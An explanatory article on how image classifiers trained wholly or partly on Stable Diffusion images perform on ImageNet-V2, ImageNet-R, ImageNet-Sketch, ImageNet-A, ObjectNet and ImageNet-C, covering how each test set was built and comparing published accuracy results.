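# How image classifiers trained on generated images perform on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and corruption benchmarks

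## The test sets and how generated training images are made

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "dragonfly" or "acoustic guitar", from a fixed list. Researchers usually train classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and test them on other photographs from the same collection. Since 2022, several groups have replaced some or all of the training photographs with generated images, usually made by a text-to-image model given a short prompt containing the class name. The groups then test the classifiers on shifted test sets, which contain the same classes as the training data but a different kind of image.

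The effect of training on generated images depends heavily on the test set. Adding generated images to real ones raises accuracy on sketches and renditions (depictions such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures). It does little or nothing for accuracy on hard photographs, which are real, unaltered pictures that classifiers often get wrong. Classifiers trained on generated images alone do poorly on photographs degraded by noise, blur or compression. Each test set has its own rule for selecting images, so the interpretation of these results depends largely on how each set was made.

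| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | Photographs like the training images |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 in each of three variants | 1,000 | New photographs gathered by the original method |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that two classifiers got wrong |
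| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 show ImageNet classes | 113 | Household objects in unusual poses and places |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Validation photographs with computed damage |

### ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-100

The standard version of ImageNet, ImageNet-1K, has 1.3 million labelled training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct class. ImageNet contains few renditions because the original annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*).

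Training on all of ImageNet-1K takes a lot of compute, so some experiments use ImageNet-100, a random subset of 100 classes with about 130,000 training images. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, ran many of their comparisons on this subset and report that the trends resemble those on the full set. However, only 19 of the subset's classes occur in ImageNet-R and only 13 in ObjectNet. With 13 classes, poor generated images of a single object can change the ObjectNet score by several points.

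### ImageNet-V2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the mildest of the shifted test sets to check whether years of competition had fitted classifiers to the particular photographs in the validation set. They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, taking Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and giving workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, nearly the original instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images and selected those that showed the target class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share of them who selected it is its selection frequency.

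From one pool of candidates the team drew three test sets, each with ten images per class:

- MatchedFrequency reproduces, class by class, the selection frequencies that the original validation photographs received from the same workers.
- Threshold0.7 contains images that at least 70% of workers selected.
- TopImages contains the ten most often selected images in each class.

All three sets were manually checked for wrong labels, but they differ greatly in difficulty. Relative to the validation set, average accuracy across the tested models fell by 11.8 points on MatchedFrequency and 3.2 on Threshold0.7, and rose by 2.1 on TopImages. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network and the usual reference model in this literature, *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) lists accuracies of 63.3%, 72.7% and 78.1% on these sets, respectively. An accuracy reported for "ImageNet-V2" is therefore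 hard to interpret unless the variant is named. Bansal and Grover use MatchedFrequency, though its 12-point drop is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that found statistical bias in how the set was built and put the corrected drop at 3.6%.

Recht and colleagues also found that accuracy on MatchedFrequency rises linearly with validation accuracy. Across models with validation accuracies from 21% to 83%, it is roughly 1.11 times the validation accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 76% should score about 64%. Studies of generated training images often use effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy is above or below a line of this kind.

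### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues reversed ImageNet's rule against drawings and paintings. They searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words for a style or medium, such as "cartoon" (as in "lighthouse cartoon"), "embroidery", "graffiti", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers kept the images that showed the right object, and graduate students then removed pictures with wrong or multiple labels.

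The team chose the 200 ImageNet classes so that confusing one with another would be a gross error, which ruled out pairs such as the Norwich and Norfolk terriers. It also favoured classes with many renditions; renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than those of radiators. ImageNet-R therefore measures performance on objects that people like to draw, sew and carve. If a generator was trained on web images, its training data probably includes these objects in many styles. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions.

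ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took an initial 100 images per class. They then deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes by hand, aiming for 50 per class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scores 12.0% on the sketches and 56.5% on the ImageNet validation set.

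Hendrycks and colleagues included in ImageNet-R the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for the classes it covers, leaving out mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Gains on both sets are therefore not fully independent evidence of the same effect.

### The filter behind ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that people can recognise and that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected them in five steps:

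1. They chose 200 classes whose confusion would count as a serious error, and downloaded photographs of them from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had supplied.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of every photograph. One network had received further training on the 200 classes alone. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network of which the team read only the 200 relevant outputs. If either network classified even one crop correctly, the team discarded the photograph.
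3. They also discarded a photograph if either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. This removed near misses.
4. Some mistakes, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, turned up far too often. The team made a shortlist in which each particular confusion appears at most 15 times.
5. Graduate students picked the final images from the shortlist by hand, keeping clear pictures that showed one class only.

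For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter reduced these to 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The students selected 80 of those. They stopped for lack of time and could have selected hundreds more.

ResNet-50's near-zero accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore a result of how the test set was built. A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering scored 2.17%, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The 2.17% does not measure how often a ResNet-50 fails on photographs in general, because the filter removed about nine in ten of the dragonfly photographs before anyone looked at them. It is more informative that the failures carry over to other networks. ResNet-152, a deeper relative, reached 6.1%, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer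 (a network built on a different principle), reached 19.0%. The team estimated the graduate students' accuracy at about 90%.

Scores on ImageNet-A start so low that a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the accuracy while adding only about 150 correct pictures out of 7,500. The filter also targeted the mistakes of networks trained on real ImageNet photographs. A network trained on different data, such as generated images, may make different mistakes, and could gain a little on ImageNet-A without being any better at photographs in general. Hendrycks and colleagues give some reason to think this effect is small. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, before the usual ImageNet training, and it still scored only 1.56%. But that network was trained on the ImageNet photographs last, so it remains unclear whether the effect is also small for a classifier never trained on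 them.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs for ObjectNet and did not use a classifier to select them. They avoided existing photographs because people who post pictures online tend to show objects in their usual places, upright and from a convenient angle, and a classifier can learn to rely on these patterns.

Mechanical Turk workers took the ObjectNet photographs in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they had at hand from ten classes, which were described in words and almost always without a picture. An animation on the worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the desired position. The worker carried the object to a specified room, posed it to match the box, and took the picture with the box overlaid on the camera view. The software randomly selected one of four rooms (kitchen,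 living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers submitted. The most common fault was photographing a screen instead of a real object, which accounted for 23% of submissions. The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that the set would not favour images that people find easy.

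Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and only those can be used to test an ImageNet classifier. They contain 18,574 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and colleagues tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018 on these classes and measured an accuracy drop of 40–45% compared with ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A ResNet-152 got 29% right, while seven human annotators got about 95%. The photographs are easy in other respects, since the objects are near the centre of the frame and mostly unobstructed.

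ObjectNet's collection method limits it to indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn, so it has no animals, vehicles on roads or buildings, whereas ImageNet-A has many animals. Some objects also still appear mostly in their typical colours, and some are harder to pose than others. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A both contain hard photographs, but the methods used to collect them are unrelated.

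### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C contains no new photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 validation images and applied 15 types of corruption by computer, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
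- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra corruption per group for further experiments. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses all 19 types, with random samples of 100,000 images at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, but they allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as other distortions.

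The original scoring method adjusts for the fact that some corruptions do more harm than others. Write E(s,c) for a classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's error rate on the same images. The corruption error is then

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types, normally expressed as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Many papers report plain average accuracy over all corruptions and severities instead, where higher is better, and the two kinds of number do not convert into each other directly.

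The mCE depends on both how many mistakes a classifier makes on clean photographs and how many more it makes once they are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term in the numerator and denominator. By this measure, the ResNets they tested were no more robust than AlexNet, and if anything less so. Their better mCE came from better accuracy on clean images. Many classifiers trained only on generated images are already weak on clean photographs, so a bad mCE does not by itself prove that such a classifier is unusually sensitive to corruption.

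### Choosing among 200 classes or 1,000

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K produces 1,000 scores per image, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 classes. An evaluator can take the highest of all 1,000 scores, counting any prediction outside the 200 classes as an error, or consider only the scores for those 200. Restricting the scores can never lower accuracy, because a correct class with the highest of all 1,000 scores also has the highest of the 200. The gain depends on how often a classifier's wrong predictions fall outside the 200 classes, which varies between classifiers, so a comparison that mixes the two methods can rank them incorrectly.

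The choice also affects how large the drop appears. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured ResNet-50's accuracy on the full validation set at 76.1%. Its accuracy is 92.1% on validation photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes alone, partly because it has fewer classes to choose from and partly because those classes are hard to confuse. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 36.1%, which is 40 points lower than on the full validation set but 56 points lower than on the matching 200 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* avoids this mismatch by restricting predictions to the 200 classes on both the renditions and the photographs.

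The ImageNet-A filter itself used 200 classes. ResNet-50's near-zero score is therefore not due to harsh scoring, and choosing among all 1,000 classes could only lower it. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-100 choose among only 100 classes, so their accuracy on the shared ImageNet-R classes is not comparable with that of an ImageNet-1K model.

### From a class name to a training picture

Much of the work uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download. Bansal and Grover describe the procedure for version 1.5. They insert a class name such as "dog" into the prompt template "a photo of a {class}". The text encoder of CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions, converts the prompt into numerical form. Stable Diffusion then starts with random noise in a compressed representation of an image and removes the noise over many small steps, using the encoded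 prompt to guide each step. A decoder turns the result into pixels. Starting from different noise with the same prompt produces a different image of a dog.

The class name in the prompt becomes the label of the generated picture. Nobody checks 1.3 million pictures, so some wrong labels remain. In a survey by Bansal and Grover, 20 graduate students judged whether images showed the intended class. They said yes in 86% of judgements on generated images and 96% on real ones. The survey covered only 40 images from ten classes, too few for a firm estimate of the error rate. *Fake it till you make it* (2022), which builds generated copies of ImageNet, lists faults in such pictures, including semantic errors, misrepresented animal and plant species, unsuitable backgrounds and a lack of variety.

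Prompt templates control the style of the generated images. Bansal and Grover used 80 templates from the original evaluation of CLIP. Several specify a photograph of a particular quality, such as "a dark photo of the {class}" or "a pixelated photo of the {class}". Others specify a different medium, such as a painting, a drawing, a sculpture, a tattoo, graffiti, "the embroidered {class}" or "the plastic {class}". These media closely match the search terms used to collect ImageNet-R, so a classifier trained on such pictures has been trained on the kind of image ImageNet-R contains, even though its training set included no ImageNet-R pictures. None of the templates quoted here specifies the poses or rooms that define ObjectNet.

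Another setting, the guidance scale, trades variety for closeness to the prompt. At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise to remove, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. *StableRep* (2023) describes the guided estimate as a linear combination of the two, which in its usual form is

guided = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model simply follows the prompted estimate. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt adds, which yields clear but rather uniform examples of the class; lower values yield more varied pictures, some of which stray from the prompt. *Fake it till you make it* uses a scale of 7.5 with 50 steps for its main experiments. The best results in *StableRep* came from values between 6 and 8, but that work learns general visual features rather than training a classifier on class labels,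 and the optimum need not be the same for both.

Generated images reflect the generator's own training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a very large collection of images and captions scraped from the web, where the kinds of drawings and paintings that ImageNet's annotators left out are common. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not credit pretraining itself, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet does not. The same objection applies to images from a generator trained on LAION. LAION may also include some of the test images, since most of the shifted test sets came from public websites. The risk is lower for ObjectNet, because its team commissioned new photographs instead of collecting them from the web.

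### Three training designs

In generated-only training, the classifier learns only from generated images, and researchers use real images only to test it or choose settings. Bansal and Grover generated 1.3 million images for this purpose, matching the size of ImageNet-1K, in about ten days on five GPUs. This design shows how far generated images can replace photographs in training, but not what a classifier could learn without real data, because the generator was trained on real images.

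Mixed training uses both real photographs and generated images. Studies usually compare a classifier trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with one trained on those photographs plus an equal number of generated images. The mixed classifier is therefore trained on twice as many distinct images and, if both classifiers go through their training sets the same number of times, receives twice as many updates. Either difference could in principle explain a gain over real photographs alone, so comparisons with an equal number of extra images from another source are more informative.

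The third design trains the image features and the classifier in separate steps. *StableRep* generates one image for each caption in a collection and trains a network on these images without class labels, so that the network learns to turn any picture into a useful set of numerical features. *StableRep* then fits a single linear layer on those features, using labelled ImageNet photographs. The final accuracy reflects how well the features separate the ImageNet classes. Because the second step uses real labelled photographs, the result is hard to compare with training only on generated images, even when every image used for the features was generated.

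Researchers can also use real photographs to guide or fine-tune the generator. Bansal and Grover gave Stable Diffusion an ImageNet photograph as a starting point, with or without the class name. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for one pass over all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs before generating training images. Fine-tuning makes the generated images more like ImageNet, which should help on the validation set, but it may also remove some of the variety in style that made web-trained generators attractive for shifted test sets.

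## Training only on generated images

In *Fake it till you make it*, Mert Bulent Sariyildiz and three co-authors trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch using only pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in place of ImageNet's training photographs, then tested them only on real images. With 100 classes, some of the classifiers recognised sketches and renditions better than a classifier trained on photographs, although they were far worse at ordinary photographs. With 1,000 classes, that lead disappeared, largely because the two experiments used different prompts.

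Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues generated the same number of images per class as ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-1K contain. They trained with strong augmentation, which randomly changes each image before the network processes it, and took one large crop and eight small ones from every image. *Supplementary Material for Fake it till you make it* compares this with milder, standard augmentation on ImageNet-100. Strong augmentation raised validation accuracy from 28.4% to 43.1% for models trained on the simplest set of generated images, and from 86.6% to 87.4% for models trained on real photographs.

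### Prompts and guidance scale

Each ImageNet class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The team took the wording of its prompts from these entries and tried four versions:

- the class name alone, with any synonyms, such as "robin, American robin, Turdus migratorius"
- the class name and its hypernym, the next broader category, which for the papillon (a dog breed) is "toy spaniel"
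- the class name and WordNet's definition, which for "pirate ship" is "a ship that is manned by pirates"
- the class name and hypernym with a random background, written as "inside" followed by one of 365 types of scene from the Places collection

The additions address faults in the pictures made from class names alone. For "papillon", Stable Diffusion produced butterflies instead of dogs, and for "pirate ship" it tended to produce cartoons and illustrations. In most classes the pictures looked alike, with the object large and central. Hypernyms and definitions corrected many of the wrong meanings, but a few hypernyms introduced new ones. The Shih-Tzu's hypernym is "toy dog", and many of the resulting pictures showed toys shaped like dogs. Random backgrounds made the pictures more varied but also caused more errors. Some pictures showed only the background, and others blended the class into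 it, such as a pirate-themed bedroom for "pirate".

When prompts had "a photo of" before the class name, accuracy on the 100 classes was 59.5%, four or five points lower than with the class name alone.

The guidance scale mattered more than the wording. Besides Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, the team tried 2.0, which gave more varied and slightly less realistic pictures. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, using all 1,000 classes, 1.3 million images per setting and a vision transformer as the classifier. They measured how recognisable the images were by having an existing ImageNet classifier label them and computing its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications. With class names as prompts, raising the scale from 1.5 to 7.5 increased the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.78, but it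 lowered a measure of variety within each class from 0.78 to 0.54 and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the images from 48.1% to 31.2%. Low guidance has remained common, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) still uses a scale of 2.0.

### Results with 100 classes

The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent for some of the ImageNet-100 classifiers. Every generated training set except the last is the same size as the real one.

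| Training images | Guidance scale | Validation | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 87.4 | 39.1 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Class name | 7.5 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 8.8 |
| Name, hypernym, background | 7.5 | 51.5 | 27.9 | 54.0 | 14.1 |
| Class name | 2.0 | 63.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
| Name, hypernym | 2.0 | 63.4 | 39.2 | 61.9 | 14.9 |
| Name, definition | 2.0 | 64.8 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 14.0 |
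| Name, hypernym, background | 2.0 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 21.9 |
| Name, definition, 50 times as many images | 2.0 | 73.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 | 17.1 |

With class names alone as prompts and a guidance scale of 2.0, the generated-only classifier beat the real-trained one by 2.7 points on sketches and by 5.8 on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and toys. It was 24 points behind on the ordinary photographs in the validation set and 12 behind on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, so training only on generated images did not make the classifier more robust in general.

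The likely reason is that the generated training set contains renditions and ImageNet contains very few. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that a noticeable share of the generated images were illustrations, computer graphics or paintings, though the prompts hadn't asked for them, and they suggest that such images may help with related test sets. The results of adding a definition to the prompts support this explanation. The definitions made the pictures of some classes look more like photographs, and accuracy rose slightly on the validation set, from 63.5% to 64.8%, but fell by 8 points on sketches and by almost 13 on ImageNet-R. On both of those sets, the classifier then did worse than the one trained on real images. Counting the illustrations in each training set would test the explanation directly, but the team did not publish a count.

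Random backgrounds had their largest effect on ImageNet-A. At a guidance scale of 2.0, adding them to the hypernym prompt raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 14.9% to 21.9% and left validation accuracy almost unchanged. This fits the mistakes that Hendrycks and colleagues saw while selecting the ImageNet-A photographs, where classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. If the training pictures show a shovel in hundreds of unrelated scenes, the background no longer helps to predict the class, so the network has to rely more on the object.

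The size of that gain is uncertain because, according to the published class lists, only 15 of the 100 classes occur in ImageNet-A. At ImageNet-A's average class size, those 15 classes would contain about 560 photographs, so the 7-point gain amounts to about 40 more correct answers. Each setting also has only one reported score, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

With definition prompts, enlarging the generated training set from the size of ImageNet-100 to fifty times that size raised validation accuracy by 8.5 points and accuracy on sketches and renditions by about 8 points each. Accuracy on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A rose by only 3 points, less than half of what random backgrounds had added without any extra images. Most of the validation gain came from the first tenfold increase, which brought accuracy to 72.4%. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic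 Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) lists about 13,000 training steps for the set the size of ImageNet-100 and 635,000 for the one fifty times larger, so the gain cannot be credited to the additional images alone.

The same 2025 paper found a similar pattern on ImageNet-100 with a vision transformer and a method that repeatedly generates images on which the classifier's predictions are uncertain. The classifier trained only on generated images scored 52.0% on sketches and 76.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.1% and 60.8% for one trained on real photographs. It scored lower than the real-photograph classifier on ImageNet-A (25.9% against 33.5%) and on the validation set (74.3% against 88.5%). The 100-class result therefore does not depend on ResNet-50 or on one set of generated images.

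### Results with 1,000 classes

For ImageNet-1K, the team compared its classifiers with two published ResNet-50 models trained on the real photographs. One is the standard model distributed with PyTorch. The other, RSB-A1, was trained with an improved recipe from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021).

| Training images | Guidance scale | Validation | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
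|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, standard recipe | – | 76.1 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Real, improved recipe (RSB-A1) | – | 80.1 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| Name, definition | 7.5 | 26.2 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Name, hypernym, background | 7.5 | 30.1 | 11.9 | 23.5 | 3.4 |
| Name, definition | 2.0 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 26.3 | 3.6 |

In *Fake it till you make it*, the best classifier trained only on generated images scored 33 points below the standard model on the validation set, 7.5 below on sketches and 10 below on ImageNet-R. The paper notes that the trend seen with 100 classes does not really hold here.

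On ImageNet-V2, the same classifier scored 43.0%, almost the same as on the validation set, while the standard model fell from 76.1% to 71.1%. The ImageNet-V2 scores are probably averages over all three variants of the dataset, two of which are easier than MatchedFrequency. The supplementary material lists all three as test data, and 71.1% is close to the average of the standard ResNet-50's usual scores on them. The classifier's stable score is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the scores are not directly comparable with MatchedFrequency scores from other papers.

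### Why 3.6% on ImageNet-A does not beat 0.0%

The standard ResNet-50 scores 0.0% on ImageNet-A because the benchmark's filter removed every photograph that a ResNet-50 got right. Almost any other network will score higher, and even the much weaker AlexNet scores 1.77%. The 3.6% in the table for training on generated images is therefore not evidence that such training helps a network handle hard photographs.

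The newly trained ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison because it was not used in the filtering. It scored 2.17%, about 1.4 points below the generated-only classifier's 3.6%, a difference of just over 100 photographs. Some or all of that difference may come from augmentation, which was stronger for the generated-only classifier than for the standard model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained other ResNet-50 networks on real photographs with different kinds of augmentation. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 6.6%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, gave 7.3%.

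RSB-A1, which has the same architecture but was trained only on real photographs, scores 11.1% on ImageNet-A, about three times the generated-only classifier's score. In the 100-class experiment, the team trained its own ResNet-50 on photographs, with the same augmentation as the generated-only classifiers. It scored 25.6% on the shared ImageNet-A classes, higher than any generated-only classifier in the study, although the filter should, if anything, have favoured training on generated images.

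### Why the lead on renditions disappeared

The 100-class and 1,000-class experiments differ in their prompts as well as their number of classes. In the 100-class experiment, the generated-only classifiers that beat the one trained on real photographs on both sketches and ImageNet-R, at normal dataset size, used the class name or the hypernym as the prompt. For ImageNet-1K, the team tried a guidance scale of 2.0 only with definitions, the prompt that had done worst on ImageNet-R with 100 classes. With definitions, the 100-class classifier also trailed the one trained on real photographs, by 5 points on sketches and 7 on ImageNet-R.

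Some decline remains when the prompt is held constant. The next table gives the accuracy of the classifier trained with definitions at a guidance scale of 2.0, as a percentage of the real-trained classifier's accuracy. For 1,000 classes, the real-trained classifier is the standard model.

| Test set | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 74% | 56% |
| Sketch | 86% | 69% |
| ImageNet-R | 88% | 73% |

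The classifier trained only on generated images did worse relative to the baselines on every test set, and the drop was slightly larger on ordinary photographs than on renditions. This looks like a general weakness at telling 1,000 classes apart rather than a specific failure on drawings. The comparison is imperfect because the 100-class baseline was trained with strong augmentation and the standard 1,000-class model was not. Against RSB-A1, the percentages for 1,000 classes are 54%, 57% and 65%.

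Fan and colleagues tested the effect of prompts with 1,000 classes by training vision transformers on one million images, either real or generated at a guidance scale of 2.0. Classifiers trained on real photographs scored 29.4% on sketches and 40.3% on ImageNet-R. Those trained on images generated from class names did clearly worse on sketches (23.0%) and about the same on ImageNet-R (41.0%). Using the 80 CLIP templates, several of which describe renditions, raised the scores to 33.5% and 52.9%, well above those for real photographs. On ImageNet-A, however, the classifier trained with these templates scored only 5.1%, against 15.6% for real photographs. So with 1,000 classes, a generated set of about ImageNet's size can beat real photographs on renditions, as larger sets also do, provided the prompts include renditions.

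That leaves the general weakness with 1,000 classes. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

ImageNet-100 shares only 19 classes with ImageNet-R, including pineapples, lobsters and pirate ships, and Stable Diffusion may draw those classes well. The team could have tested this by scoring its 1,000-class classifiers on the same 19 classes, but it doesn't report doing so. This cannot explain the results on ImageNet-Sketch, which includes all 100 classes.

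Ambiguous class names are unlikely to account for most of the 1,000-class classifier's 33-point deficit, since its prompts already included definitions. Prompts with definitions or hypernyms are a partial test of how much ambiguity matters. Adding definitions raised 100-class validation accuracy by almost 5 points at a guidance scale of 7.5, and by just over one point at 2.0. Sariyildiz and colleagues found only two of the 100 classes, "papillon" and "wing", whose images showed entirely the wrong meaning. At least three more were partly wrong. For example, "green mamba" produced some cars of that name as well as snakes.

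With 1,000 classes and a guidance scale of 2.0, Fan and colleagues found no benefit from the longer prompts. Class names alone gave 47.8% accuracy on the validation set, while adding hypernyms gave 45.2% and adding definitions gave 45.1%. However, the longer prompts may have had less ambiguity to remove, because the class names included ones such as "cricket insect", which already rules out the sport.

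ImageNet-1K contains many similar species, breeds and objects. In a random subset of 100 classes, each class has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing alongside its closest lookalike, so a classifier that has learned roughly what a terrier looks like can often find the right answer. With all 1,000 classes, it has to distinguish between terrier breeds. Having to make these distinctions would hurt a classifier trained only on generated images most if the generator confuses the lookalikes.

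Sariyildiz and colleagues saw signs of such confusion in the generated images, but they judged the images by eye and did not measure the effect on accuracy. Male fiddler crabs have one greatly enlarged claw, which is prominent in the real photographs but did not appear consistently in the generated ones. The generated crabs also varied more in shape and colour than a single species would. The team saw the same problem in many other animals and fungi, though less in dog breeds, perhaps because the web has so many pictures of dogs. Their supplementary material also cites Luccioni and Rolnick, who found that 12% of ImageNet's wild-animal images have the wrong label. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn some of those errors and score well by repeating them, an advantage that a classifier trained only on generated images does not have.

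Fan and colleagues' per-class measurements give stronger evidence that the problem lies in the generator. For each of the 1,000 classes, they compared how recognisable the generated images were with how quickly the classifier improved as they added more images. Classes with more recognisable images improved faster, while variety within a class made almost no difference. The 40 classes they list as poor for Stable Diffusion include wall clocks, canoes and shower curtains as well as tiger cats, vine snakes and Lakeland terriers, so confusion between similar animals explains only part of the problem.

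Sariyildiz's team also kept the features learned from the generated ImageNet-1K images and replaced the final layer with a new linear layer trained on real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.4%, compared with 75.8% for the standard model's features under the same procedure. The network had therefore learned most of the visual distinctions it needed, and much of the original deficit came from how it assigned them to classes. This could be because the generated images often represent their classes wrongly, or because the features respond somewhat differently to photographs than to generated images. Training the new layer on photographs corrects for both.

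## Adding generated images to ImageNet

Classifiers trained only on generated images do much worse on ordinary photographs, even when they gain on sketches. Training on both photographs and generated images avoids most of that loss. Bansal and Grover added 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images to the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet-1K. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on sketches and 14 on ImageNet-R, stayed level on the validation set, and fell slightly on two sets of new photographs. Most of the gain depends on prompts for renditions, and many of those prompts include the same media as the searches used to collect ImageNet-R.

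### Results with 1,000 classes

The table compares two ResNeXt-50 classifiers, one trained only on the ImageNet photographs and the other on those photographs plus images that Bansal and Grover generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 80 CLIP templates. ResNeXt-50 is a variant of ResNet-50 that splits much of its computation into parallel groups. All figures are top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Photographs only | Photographs and generated images | Change |
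|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 78.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.0 | 40.1 | +15.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 42.2 | 56.2 | +14.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 68.5 | 66.5 | −2.0 |
| ObjectNet | 40.6 | 39.4 | −1.2 |

The classifier correctly labeled about 7,500 more of the 50,000 sketches and about 4,200 more of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images. Wrong labels and badly drawn species among the generated images seem to have done little harm, since the validation score did not change. The classifier could still learn the difference between two breeds of terrier from the photographs, which are absent in generated-only training.

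The losses on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are harder to interpret. The standard error of the accuracy difference between two classifiers due to the choice of test pictures is at most about 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.5 on ObjectNet. Both losses are more than twice that, so the choice of pictures probably doesn't explain them. Chance differences between training runs still could, since they often change accuracy on shifted test sets by about a point.

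ResNeXt-50's loss on ObjectNet is also not typical. Bansal and Grover found an average gain of about one point on ObjectNet across five architectures. Mixed training therefore shifts ObjectNet accuracy by a point or two, up or down depending on the network. These changes are much smaller than the gains on sketches and renditions.

### Twice as many training images

The mixed classifier was trained on 2.6 million images, twice as many as the other, but it was no more accurate on the validation set. The larger number of images is therefore unlikely to explain its gains elsewhere.

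Experiments with real photographs also count against this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet-1K. This raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 36.1% to 37.2%. Pretraining on extra photographs differs from mixing them into the training set, but if ten times as many images added only about one point, doubling the number is unlikely to add 14.

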